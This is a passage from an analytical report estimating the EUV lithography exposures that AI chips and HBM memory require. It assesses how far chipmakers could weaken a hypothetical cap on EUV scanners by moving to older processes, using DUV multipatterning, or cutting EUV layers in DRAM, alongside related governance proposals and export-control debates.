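ASML's averages for 2025 are almost the same as Patel's figures. *Business model and capital allocation strategy* (Dassen, 2024) gives 5 exposures for DRAM and 19 to 21 for advanced logic. Patel may have started from these averages, so the match is weak confirmation.

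Reports about individual memory makers provide a better check. Three companies supply nearly all HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Their recent DRAM generations are called 1a, 1b and 1c, or 1α, 1β and 1γ at Micron. For HBM4, the version in Rubin, Samsung uses 1c while its rivals use the older 1b, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Fuels HBM4 Race* (2026).

| Maker | Share of HBM bits in 2026 | DRAM generation in HBM4 | EUV layers |
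|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 50% | 1b | 4 |
| Samsung | 28% | 1c | 6 or 7 |
| Micron | About 22% | 1β | 0 |

TrendForce (2026) projects the first two shares, and Micron's is the remainder. Chen gives the EUV layer count for SK hynix. Samsung's count comes from Lee (2025). *The number of EUV layers will be reduced by 30%* reports that Samsung had planned eight or nine layers but cut back because each one made the later etching harder and hurt yields. TechInsights' *Micron LPDDR5 16 Gb Non-EUVL Chip Found in Apple iPhone 15 Pro* confirms that Micron's 1β chips use no EUV.

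Weighted by share, the average is 3.7 to 4.0 exposures per wafer, assuming one exposure per layer. At four per wafer, the total for a gigawatt would be 1.86 million, which Patel could reasonably have rounded to 2 million. Five exposures per wafer is a little high for HBM4 but fair for the next generation, HBM4E. SK hynix plans to use 1c for HBM4E in 2027, and that process reportedly has five or six EUV layers. Micron will use 1γ, which has one. If Samsung stays on 1c and the shares don't change, the average rises to between 4.4 and 5.2.

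### The gain in total output

Let s be logic's share of all the exposures that a unit of compute needs, and let r be the factor by which a new process reduces logic's exposures per unit of compute. Memory still needs its share, 1 − s, while logic now needs s / r. With a fixed budget, total output therefore changes by

gain = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / r)

At five exposures per DRAM wafer, memory takes 850,000 of the 2.03 million exposures, so s is about 0.58. The table uses each process's estimated compute per exposure relative to N3P.

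| Logic process | r | Total output, N3P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| N4P | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| N2, at 28 or 20 exposures | 0.82 or 1.15 | 0.89 or 1.08 |
| 7 nm with five EUV exposures | 1.28 to 1.40 | 1.15 to 1.20 |
| N5 with half its EUV exposures moved to DUV | Up to 1.63 | Up to 1.29 |
| Any process without EUV | No limit | 2.4 |

If logic used no EUV, the term s / r would be zero, and the gain would be 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4. No change to the logic process can gain more than this unless each unit of compute needs less memory or that memory needs fewer exposures. At four exposures per DRAM wafer, the limit would be 2.7.

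The ceiling will probably fall. Dassen expected DRAM to need 7 to 10 exposures by 2030, and logic 25 to 30. With the same mix of wafers, the ceiling would be about 2.2 at the low end of both ranges and 2.0 at the high end. The exposure forecasts are a scanner maker's forecasts of demand for its own machines, and they count each High-NA exposure as two ordinary ones.

AI processors are also getting more memory. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin, but it has only twice as many compute dies. If the DRAM wafers needed per unit of compute doubled, the ceiling would drop to 1.7, and moving logic to 7 nm with five EUV exposures would raise total output by only 10% to 13%.

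### DRAM with fewer EUV layers

Memory makers can also use fewer EUV exposures, and in the 1b generation this barely reduced density. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook* (Choe, 2025) gives measurements for one chip each from Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. Micron's, made without EUV, holds 435 million bits per mm², compared with 447 million for Samsung's and 431 million for SK hynix's. Micron's memory cell is 8% larger than Samsung's, but the whole chip is only 3% less dense. The chips are different kinds of DRAM, so differences this small may have nothing to do with lithography.

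China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, also works without EUV, but its newest chip in Choe's comparison holds only 239 million bits per mm². Micron fits 1.8 times as many with the same kind of scanners, so most of CXMT's lag must have causes other than the lack of EUV.

EUV seems more useful in the next generation. Micron's *1γ (1-gamma) DDR5 DRAM* claims over 30% more bits per wafer than 1β, with EUV on a single layer. A company that stayed on 1β would get about 23% fewer bits from each wafer. Giving up EUV alone would probably reduce bits per wafer by less, because Micron also introduced better transistors and a new layout.

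Returning to an older DRAM generation would save few EUV exposures per bit. SK hynix's 1b process uses four exposures per wafer. If moving to 1c gave the company 30% more bits per wafer, as it did for Micron, producing the same number of bits on 1b as on one 1c wafer would take 5.2 exposures (4 × 1.3). The 1c process would therefore use slightly fewer exposures per bit than 1b if it needs five per wafer, and 15% more if it needs six. In either case, the saving has to come mainly from replacing EUV layers within a generation.

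TrendForce's *Micron Pioneers 1γ DDR5 Samples with Reduced EUV Use* (2025) cites an industry source who said that DUV multipatterning could replace one EUV layer without much trouble, but that replacing more than about three is harder. Chen notes that only about ten DRAM layers are too fine for a single DUV exposure, far fewer than in advanced logic.

Suppose that memory makers used one EUV exposure per wafer instead of five and lost 10% of their bits. Memory's exposures per bit would fall by a factor of 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, so with N3P logic unchanged, total output would rise by

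1 / (0.42 / 4.5 + 0.58) ≈ 1.48

The 10% loss is an invented figure, but the result doesn't depend on it much. A 48% gain is more than twice what moving the logic to 7 nm with five EUV exposures would achieve, and it needs no new AI processor. DRAM made with no EUV would raise the gain to about 72%. Micron already ships HBM4 made this way for Rubin, according to its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). Sources disagree on whether Micron's HBM4 is as fast as Samsung's. TrendForce reports that Micron claims speeds above 11 gigabits a second per connection, about what Nvidia wants, while Chiam and colleagues say that Micron is lagging.

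A more radical way to save DRAM wafers would be to replace HBM with ordinary DRAM, which holds three to four times as many bits per wafer. Dwarkesh Patel suggested this for AI agents that can work slowly. Dylan Patel replied that processors would then spend most of their time waiting. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections, each making about 10 billion transfers a second, along roughly 13 mm of a chip's edge:

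2,048 × 10 / 8 ≈ 2,560 gigabytes a second

By Patel's figures, ordinary DDR5 memory provides 64 to 128 gigabytes a second in the same space. Switching to it would give the chip more capacity but cut its memory bandwidth by at least 95%. Patel also doubted that slow models had much of a market, because the most valuable tasks are usually urgent.

### Electricity for the same compute

At the same speed, N5 uses 30% less power than N7, by TSMC's usual figure. N3E saves about another third, and N2 saves 30% more, as Jones reports. The savings multiply, so a circuit on N2 uses

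0.70 × 0.67 × 0.70 ≈ 0.33

times as much power as the same circuit on N7. The table also includes N4P, which uses 22% less power than N5, and N2P, for which TSMC claims a 36% saving over N3E.

| Process | Power at the same speed, N7 = 1 | Electricity for the same compute, N3E = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| N7 | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| N5 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| N4P | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| N3E | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| N2 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
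| N2P | 0.30 | 0.64 |

These figures can't simply be added to the estimates of compute per exposure, which assume that designers choose extra speed over lower power. An N3E chip that runs 18% faster than an N5 chip at the same power uses only 15% less energy per operation. If designers choose speed, N7 needs about 1.4 times as much electricity as N3E for the same compute, rather than 2.1 times. Staying on N4P takes between 6% and 16% more electricity than moving to N3E, and few buyers would care about that in a shortage.

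TSMC's announced power savings may be too low. Jones measured the bars in a TSMC graph of power efficiency and found a 55% improvement from N3 to N2, while the announced 30% cut in power is equivalent to a 43% improvement. The graph shows larger gains than TSMC had announced for every process from N7 on. TSMC left the graph out of the final version of its paper.

Memory uses about the same power beside a 7 nm chip as beside a 3 nm one, which narrows the gap in power efficiency between whole systems. But older chips need more links to one another, which widens it. Huawei's Horinger data centre needs about three times as much power per unit of 16-bit compute as Rubin systems, though part of that difference may come from its chips' older design.

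This makes a gigawatt a poor unit for comparing processes, because it measures the electricity chips use rather than the compute they provide. Two million exposures are enough for one gigawatt of Rubin systems. With logic made on a 7 nm process without EUV, the same exposures would support about 2.4 times as much compute, but those systems would use roughly three to five gigawatts, so counting gigawatts would overstate the gain.

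The same confusion affects Dwarkesh Patel's guess that 7 nm lines could add 50 or 100 gigawatts. A year's output from those lines might match the compute of 16 gigawatts of Rubin systems, but it would use about 22 to 34 gigawatts. His guess is therefore too high for both compute and electricity, though it is closer for electricity.

The extra electricity is affordable. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs about $0.7 billion a year, while Dylan Patel puts the rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at roughly $10 billion a year. Doubling the power bill would add about 7% to that rent. The additional buildings, cooling and power supply would be a larger expense, but they are quicker to build than chip factories. Patel says a data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon has finished some in eight months.

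### Factory space

Factory space is harder to add. TSMC did not have enough cleanroom space to meet 3 nm demand in 2026, and replacing EUV with DUV takes more space.

A standard N5 process has about 70 masks, and moving half its EUV exposures to DUV would raise that to 84 to 91. If the floor space needed per wafer grows in proportion to the number of masks, a full factory would make 17% to 23% fewer of the modified wafers. With no EUV, N5 would need 111 masks, and the factory would make 37% fewer wafers. The loss might be smaller, because removing EUV scanners frees some floor space.

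Moving to 7 nm takes even more factory space for the same compute. It takes about three N7 wafers to match one N3P wafer, and N7 has slightly more masks than the 70 or so that Patel gives for 3 nm, so the work would fill more than three times as much factory floor. This is acceptable if the 7 nm lines already exist and would otherwise be little used, but building new ones is hard to justify.

Memory makers are also short of cleanroom space. Micron says the shortage is holding back DRAM supply, and it plans to use more EUV in its next generation, 1δ, partly to save floor space. A large cut in DRAM's EUV layers would reverse that plan when memory is already scarce. The 48% gain in the earlier example depends on memory makers finding room for about 11% more wafers, with extra steps on each, and also for the memory that 48% more systems would need.

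TSMC is also reducing the older capacity that a chipmaker would want to return to. It is converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and capex buoyed by multiyear AI megatrend*. A factory in Japan that TSMC first planned for 6 nm and 7 nm chips will instead make 3 nm chips from 2028.

These conversions show that the two processes can share many machines, so the conversions are probably reversible. TSMC also plans for some factories to be able to make 7, 5 and 3 nm chips, which would let it switch between them more easily. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC already sends some 3 nm wafers to other factories for certain layers. In principle, it could also send wafers out for extra DUV layers if an older factory had idle scanners.

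### What could change in one year and in three

| Step | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Make a 5 nm wafer with half its EUV exposures moved to DUV | Just over four months | Jones's cost model |
| Equip an existing factory building for new products | About a year and a half | Micron |
| Prepare a new chip for a TSMC process | At least two to three years | SemiWiki |
| Build a new chip factory | Two to three years | SemiWiki |
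| Bring the new factory to full production | One to two more years | SemiWiki |

The Micron figure is based on a factory in Tongluo, Taiwan, that Micron bought in March 2026. Micron expects meaningful shipments from the existing building in its 2028 financial year, which begins around September 2027. The figure for a new chip is based on how far ahead customers start working with TSMC, so it includes planning and reserving capacity as well as design. A company in a hurry might take less time, particularly on an old process that engineers know well.

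New masks also take time, but their cost is not an obstacle. Semiconductor Engineering puts the price of an unpatterned EUV mask blank at about $100,000, so the blanks for 19 masks cost under $2 million, compared with the $50 billion for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity.

Within one year of a cap, chipmakers would mostly have to use existing designs. Nvidia could make more Blackwell chips and fewer Rubins, but by the estimates above this would slightly reduce total output. It could restart the A100 on N7 and use no EUV for the logic, but each A100 die does only a quarter as much 16-bit arithmetic as a Blackwell die, and the A100 would still need HBM. Companies with chips on N6 could move some of them back to N7, saving up to five exposures per wafer. TSMC says a company can transfer an N7 design to N6 without changing the size of the die, and such designs should be the easiest to move back.

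Memory offers a better chance of an early gain. If memory makers replaced one of five EUV exposures with DUV and kept the same number of bits, total output would rise by about 9%. Even this could take most of a year, because Nvidia has to approve the result. When Nvidia asked for faster HBM4, all three suppliers had to revise their designs and submit new samples, and TrendForce pushed back its forecast for mass production. Buyers could also order more from Micron, but its first new factory in Idaho won't produce wafers until mid-2027.

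Three years would allow larger changes. Nvidia or a competitor could bring a modern 7 nm chip to production, and TSMC could write new design rules for a 5 nm process with fewer EUV layers. Memory makers could replace several EUV layers instead of one. TrendForce's *The Race to 2028* (2026) reports that Samsung and SK hynix also hope to use High-NA scanners for DRAM by 2028. Those scanners could save exposures if the cap didn't count each High-NA pass as two.

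Factory space would still limit how many of these chips they could make. TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a process that has reached its target, though it has made an exception for 3 nm. TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026) puts new 3 nm production in Arizona in the second half of 2027 and in Japan in 2028. TSMC could equip those buildings for an older process instead, but it would lose 3 nm output. If it began a new factory on the day the cap took effect, the building might be ready within three years, but full production would take another year or two.

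## How far node choice weakens a cap on EUV tools

Several proposals for controlling AI through hardware name EUV scanners as a point of control. None sets a maximum number of scanners or exposures, and nobody else seems to have published such a limit, so an EUV cap remains hypothetical. Under a moderate cap, chipmakers could probably raise AI compute by about a third within three years by making modern chips on existing 7 nm lines. Going back to N5-class processes would slightly reduce AI compute.

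### Proposals that name EUV tools

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans very large training runs and tracks the chips needed for them.

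Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would follow AI chips from the factories that make the logic and HBM, through testing, packaging and assembly, to a declared data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The accompanying notes also suggest monitoring key inputs, including EUV scanners.

The draft restricts transfers of chipmaking equipment more tightly than transfers of AI chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but the agreement's executive council would have to approve a transfer of equipment by consensus. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips last only a few years, while a country that acquired the equipment and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer. The provision closest to a cap on EUV scanners lets the council limit the total number of AI chips made each year, but it gives no figure.

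Other proposals combine the same elements differently. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists restrictions on EUV machines alongside factory inspections, which could enforce a limit on how many chips a factory makes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) puts EUV scanners at the top of a proposed register of chipmaking equipment. It also suggests national production quotas for AI chips, like those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) proposes chip tracking, a presumption against selling equipment outside the agreement, and a halt to all new production in the worst case.

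All of these plans depend on there being few suppliers, and ASML's monopoly makes EUV scanners especially easy to count. But a register of scanners would show only where the machines are, not how much compute a factory gets from each exposure.

### Three responses to the same budget

Suppose a cap left AI companies with about 20 million EUV exposures a year, including those for memory. About 34 scanners could make that many at Dylan Patel's rate of 75 wafers an hour. These exposures would be enough for ten gigawatts of Rubin systems, and the table sets the compute and electricity use of those systems at 100 each.

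It also assumes that existing 7 nm lines can make 1.8 million wafers a year, which is Dwarkesh Patel's rough guess, and that AI companies can get half of them. The companies would keep making N3P chips with the remaining exposures.

| Response | Compute after one year | Compute after three years | Electricity after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on N3P | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Move to N5 class | 91 | 96 | 102 to 111 |
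| Add 7 nm chips with five EUV exposures | 100 | 107 to 110 | 130 to 175 |
| Add 7 nm chips without EUV | Up to 110 | 132 to 135 | 155 to 200 |

The electricity figures use N3E's efficiency for N3P, so they slightly understate the extra power that older processes need.

In the first year, moving to N5 class means making Blackwells instead of Rubins. Blackwell does about 15% less 16-bit arithmetic per logic exposure, or 9% less per exposure when memory's exposures are included. The loss would be much larger at 4 bits. After three years, a new design on N4P could close most of the gap, but it would still need about 40% more logic wafers than N3P and deliver slightly less compute. A chipmaker has little reason to choose N5 class under an EUV cap unless it also moves some of the process's EUV layers to DUV.

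The 7 nm process with five EUV exposures adds no AI compute in the first year, because nobody has designed a modern AI chip for it. After three years it adds 7% to 10%. Moving all the logic to this process would raise the gain to between 15% and 20%, but would take 1.8 to 1.9 million wafers a year, which is at least the assumed output of all the 7 nm lines.

The largest gain comes from 7 nm chips made without EUV. Half of the existing lines would make 900,000 wafers a year, which could match the compute of 300,000 to 327,000 N3P wafers. Ten gigawatts of Rubin systems need 550,000 N3P wafers, so the 7 nm chips would contribute 55 to 59 points. Their memory would use about 23% to 25% of the exposure budget and reduce N3P's contribution to 75 to 77 points. The total would be 132 to 135 points.

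These figures assume that a new 7 nm chip keeps all of Nvidia's recent design improvements. If it fell as far short as Huawei's Ascend 950 did, the gain would be about a quarter rather than a third.

In the first year, the only high-end Nvidia design ready for these lines is the A100. New wafers take about four months to make, so the lines would deliver about 600,000 wafers by the end of the year, enough to raise total compute by 10%. That gain assumes A100s need no more memory per unit of compute than Rubins. It would disappear if the A100s' memory took 2.4 times as many exposures.

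Moving all the logic to DUV would be a mistake unless factories had much more room. With half of the existing 7 nm lines and no N3P, total compute would fall to between 55 and 59, and about three-quarters of the exposures would go unused. To reach the theoretical maximum of about 240, chipmakers would need 3.6 to 3.9 million 7 nm wafers a year, more than twice the assumed capacity. A strict cap might leave some 3 nm lines idle, and TSMC could convert them to provide part of the space needed.

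Because the number of 7 nm wafers is fixed, they add a larger share of compute when the cap is tighter. With a budget of 5 million exposures, N3P alone would provide 25 points of compute, and the same 7 nm lines would more than double that to nearly 60. With a budget of 40 million, they would add only about 16% to 17%.

Limited electricity could prevent these gains, because a company with a fixed power supply would get less compute from any of the older processes than from N3P. Switching to an older process therefore works only if data-centre owners add generating capacity, which they can probably afford.

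Memory makers could weaken the cap further by using less EUV. If they cut DRAM from five EUV exposures per wafer to one, with a 10% loss of bits, and logic makers used N5 with half its EUV layers moved to DUV, the same EUV capacity could support up to 2.2 times as much compute. Both changes need extra factory space, so chipmakers are unlikely to complete them within three years.

### What buyers did when 3 nm ran short

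The 2026 shortage of 3 nm wafers is the nearest real example of a cap on EUV tools, and AI companies did not go back to older processes in response. Chiam and colleagues found that the main AI chip families still moved to 3 nm, and AMD planned to go further and make the MI400's compute dies on N2.

TSMC responded by getting more from its existing factories. Chiam and colleagues expected its 3 nm lines to run above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of the year, partly because TSMC was sending some process layers to other factories. They thought customers short of 3 nm wafers might sell their existing products for longer or move directly to N2. Phone makers were already planning to adopt N2, and the shortage probably made them switch sooner. Blackwell continued to outsell Rubin, but Chiam and colleagues attributed that to Blackwell's more mature platform and supply chain.

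This is weak evidence about an EUV cap because TSMC was short of cleanroom space, and that shortage favours the process that delivers the most compute per square metre. Under a cap on exposures, the number of EUV passes also matters.

If equipment supply holds back TSMC's expansion, its choice of processes in 2027 and 2028 will be much more informative than its choices in 2026. KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters article from October 2026, quotes an investor who says ASML is now the bottleneck. ASML was considering about a dozen EUV machines beyond the 110 it had planned for 2028, but the first part of its factory expansion in Eindhoven won't open until 2029. However, TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment supply to hold back its expansion.

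The shortage also showed that taking exposures from other products is an easier way to get them. AI was due to take a larger share of 3 nm output in 2027, mostly from phones and PCs. Memory production could also shift toward AI. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free DRAM equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand. Because HBM takes up more wafer area per bit, the freed wafers would increase HBM supply by only about 20% to 27%.

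### Counting DUV scanners too

A government could discourage a return to DUV by limiting immersion scanners too. The nearest example is the US debate about exporting them to China, although the aim there is to hold back one country rather than to limit AI everywhere.

Fedasiuk and Torres, of the American Enterprise Institute, recommend that the United States control scanners by measurable capabilities, such as how accurately they align one layer with another. Current rules rely partly on what the buyer says it will make. They also want officials to refuse sales of advanced lithography equipment to China by default, and ASML to stop servicing capable DUV scanners already there. CNAS also urges broad restrictions on sales and servicing, and wants Germany and South Korea to join because Germany supplies optics and South Korea supplies HBM.

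Congress is considering similar measures in the MATCH Act. Asia Times reports that the bill targets all DUV immersion systems and would extend US controls to foreign machines containing American technology if allies did not adopt matching rules. Allies would have 150 days to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). In August, TrendForce reported that the bill had bipartisan support. In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government had called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners.

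The disagreement is partly about money. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026. CNAS accepts that ASML and its Japanese competitors would lose business under a ban and that China would retaliate, but considers this harm modest compared with the danger of China taking the lead in AI.

A worldwide limit that also covered immersion scanners would affect more than AI chips. Ball (2025), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, pointed out that the same scanners can make both 7 nm and 28 nm chips. A rule could count four immersion exposures as one EUV exposure, which would remove most of the advantage of moving a 5 nm layer to DUV. But factories making 28 nm chips would then compete with AI for the same exposure allowance, unless the rule exempted them. Inspectors would have to check what each scanner was printing, so counting machines would no longer be enough.

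New controls would also come late for China, which received 70% of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2024, according to CNAS. *Inclusive governance takes center stage* (The Standard, 2026) reports that China has started to make its own, with five planned for 2026 and about 20 for 2027. If those 25 machines worked as well as ASML's, they could replace about 11 EUV scanners at the exchange rate for 5 nm layers. Some critics fear that stricter controls would speed up this effort. CNAS replies that China is already committed to making its own tools, and that losing foreign ones would slow it down. A ban on servicing would probably have the quickest effect.

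### Limiting chips, compute or factories

A limit on total compute would remove the incentive to change processes, because a 7 nm chip would use as much of the allowance as a 3 nm chip of the same speed. But it is hard to decide what to count. A limit on the number of chips would encourage larger packages, such as Nvidia's four-die Rubin Ultra. A limit on arithmetic would have to specify the number format, since Rubin's lead over Blackwell is much larger at 4 bits than at 16.

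Inspectors would also have to recognise AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is currently feasible because AI chips have a lot of HBM and specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic. HBM is the less reliable sign, since Huawei already makes an Ascend processor that uses slower memory. For production quotas, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers record every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof log, which regulators would compare with factory output and shipping data.

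This kind of checking requires access to the factories, whatever tools they use. Fewer than 20 factories can make the necessary chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to detecting new factories or confirming that a factory has shut down. They think inspecting working factories would be harder and take significant effort to implement. Companies may also object because verification could expose sensitive information, as Scher and colleagues accept.

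The list of factories must not be limited to those with EUV scanners, because that would leave out SMIC and could leave out TSMC's older 7 nm lines. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by covering any facility that makes AI chips or might be able to. Barnett and colleagues' proposed moratorium is less clear, since countries would verify that nobody is making new "cutting-edge" chips. If "cutting-edge" meant 5 nm or better, a modern 7 nm AI chip would be exempt.

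Another approach would have chips record how much computing they do, instead of limiting production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari also warns that governments may have limited time to take advantage of the concentration of chip manufacturing. Controls on factories and equipment could start sooner than on-chip recording.

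### How much an EUV cap would slow AI

Suppose a rule stopped all deliveries of new EUV scanners from the start of 2027. By Morningstar's figures, ASML could otherwise make 195 across 2027 and 2028. If the world had 300 to 350 scanners when the rule began, the fleet would have grown by 55% to 65% without the rule.

Older processes could replace only part of that growth. At AI's 2025 share of exposures, making modern 7 nm chips on half of the existing lines would add about 15% to 23% to AI compute, and a new design would take most of the period to arrive. DUV scanners could not easily fill the gap either. ASML's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028 is 390 immersion machines. Even if chipmakers used all of them to replace EUV layers, the machines would do the work of about 177 EUV scanners, fewer than the 195 that the rule had blocked. Other customers also need most of those machines.

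A cap would also make some kinds of evasion easier to detect. A company switching to DUV would have to order many more immersion scanners, nearly all from ASML, and might have to build new factories. Its data centres would also be easier to spot because they would use more power for the same computing capacity. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find sites as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. The computing equipment at a site that size would draw about 7 megawatts at the power use estimated for Rubin, and about 21 megawatts at the rate estimated for Huawei's Horinger data centre.

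The main weakness of a general cap is that AI companies could outbid makers of phones, PCs and other products for EUV exposures. AI used at most about a quarter of the world's exposures in 2025. If AI companies could buy all of them, their supply would rise four- or fivefold without new scanners. No change of process would have nearly as large an effect, so a cap meant to limit AI would need a separate allowance for AI chips and their memory.

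A cap on the number of scanners would also weaken as upgrades and better settings made each one faster. Limiting exposures would prevent this, but regulators would then need reliable records from every scanner instead of a list of scanner locations.

The cap would therefore be most useful for slowing growth over two or three years, if chipmakers couldn't shift exposures from other products to AI. With more time, they could redesign their processors, move layers to DUV and remove EUV from most of their DRAM. The cap would then have to become stricter to have the same effect, and even a cap of zero would allow 7 nm chips with memory made without EUV.

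A cap on EUV tools would also affect countries unequally. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix would have to work within the cap, while SMIC, which has no EUV scanners, could keep expanding. The United States would have little reason to agree to such a cap with China unless the agreement also limited the AI chips that SMIC makes with DUV.
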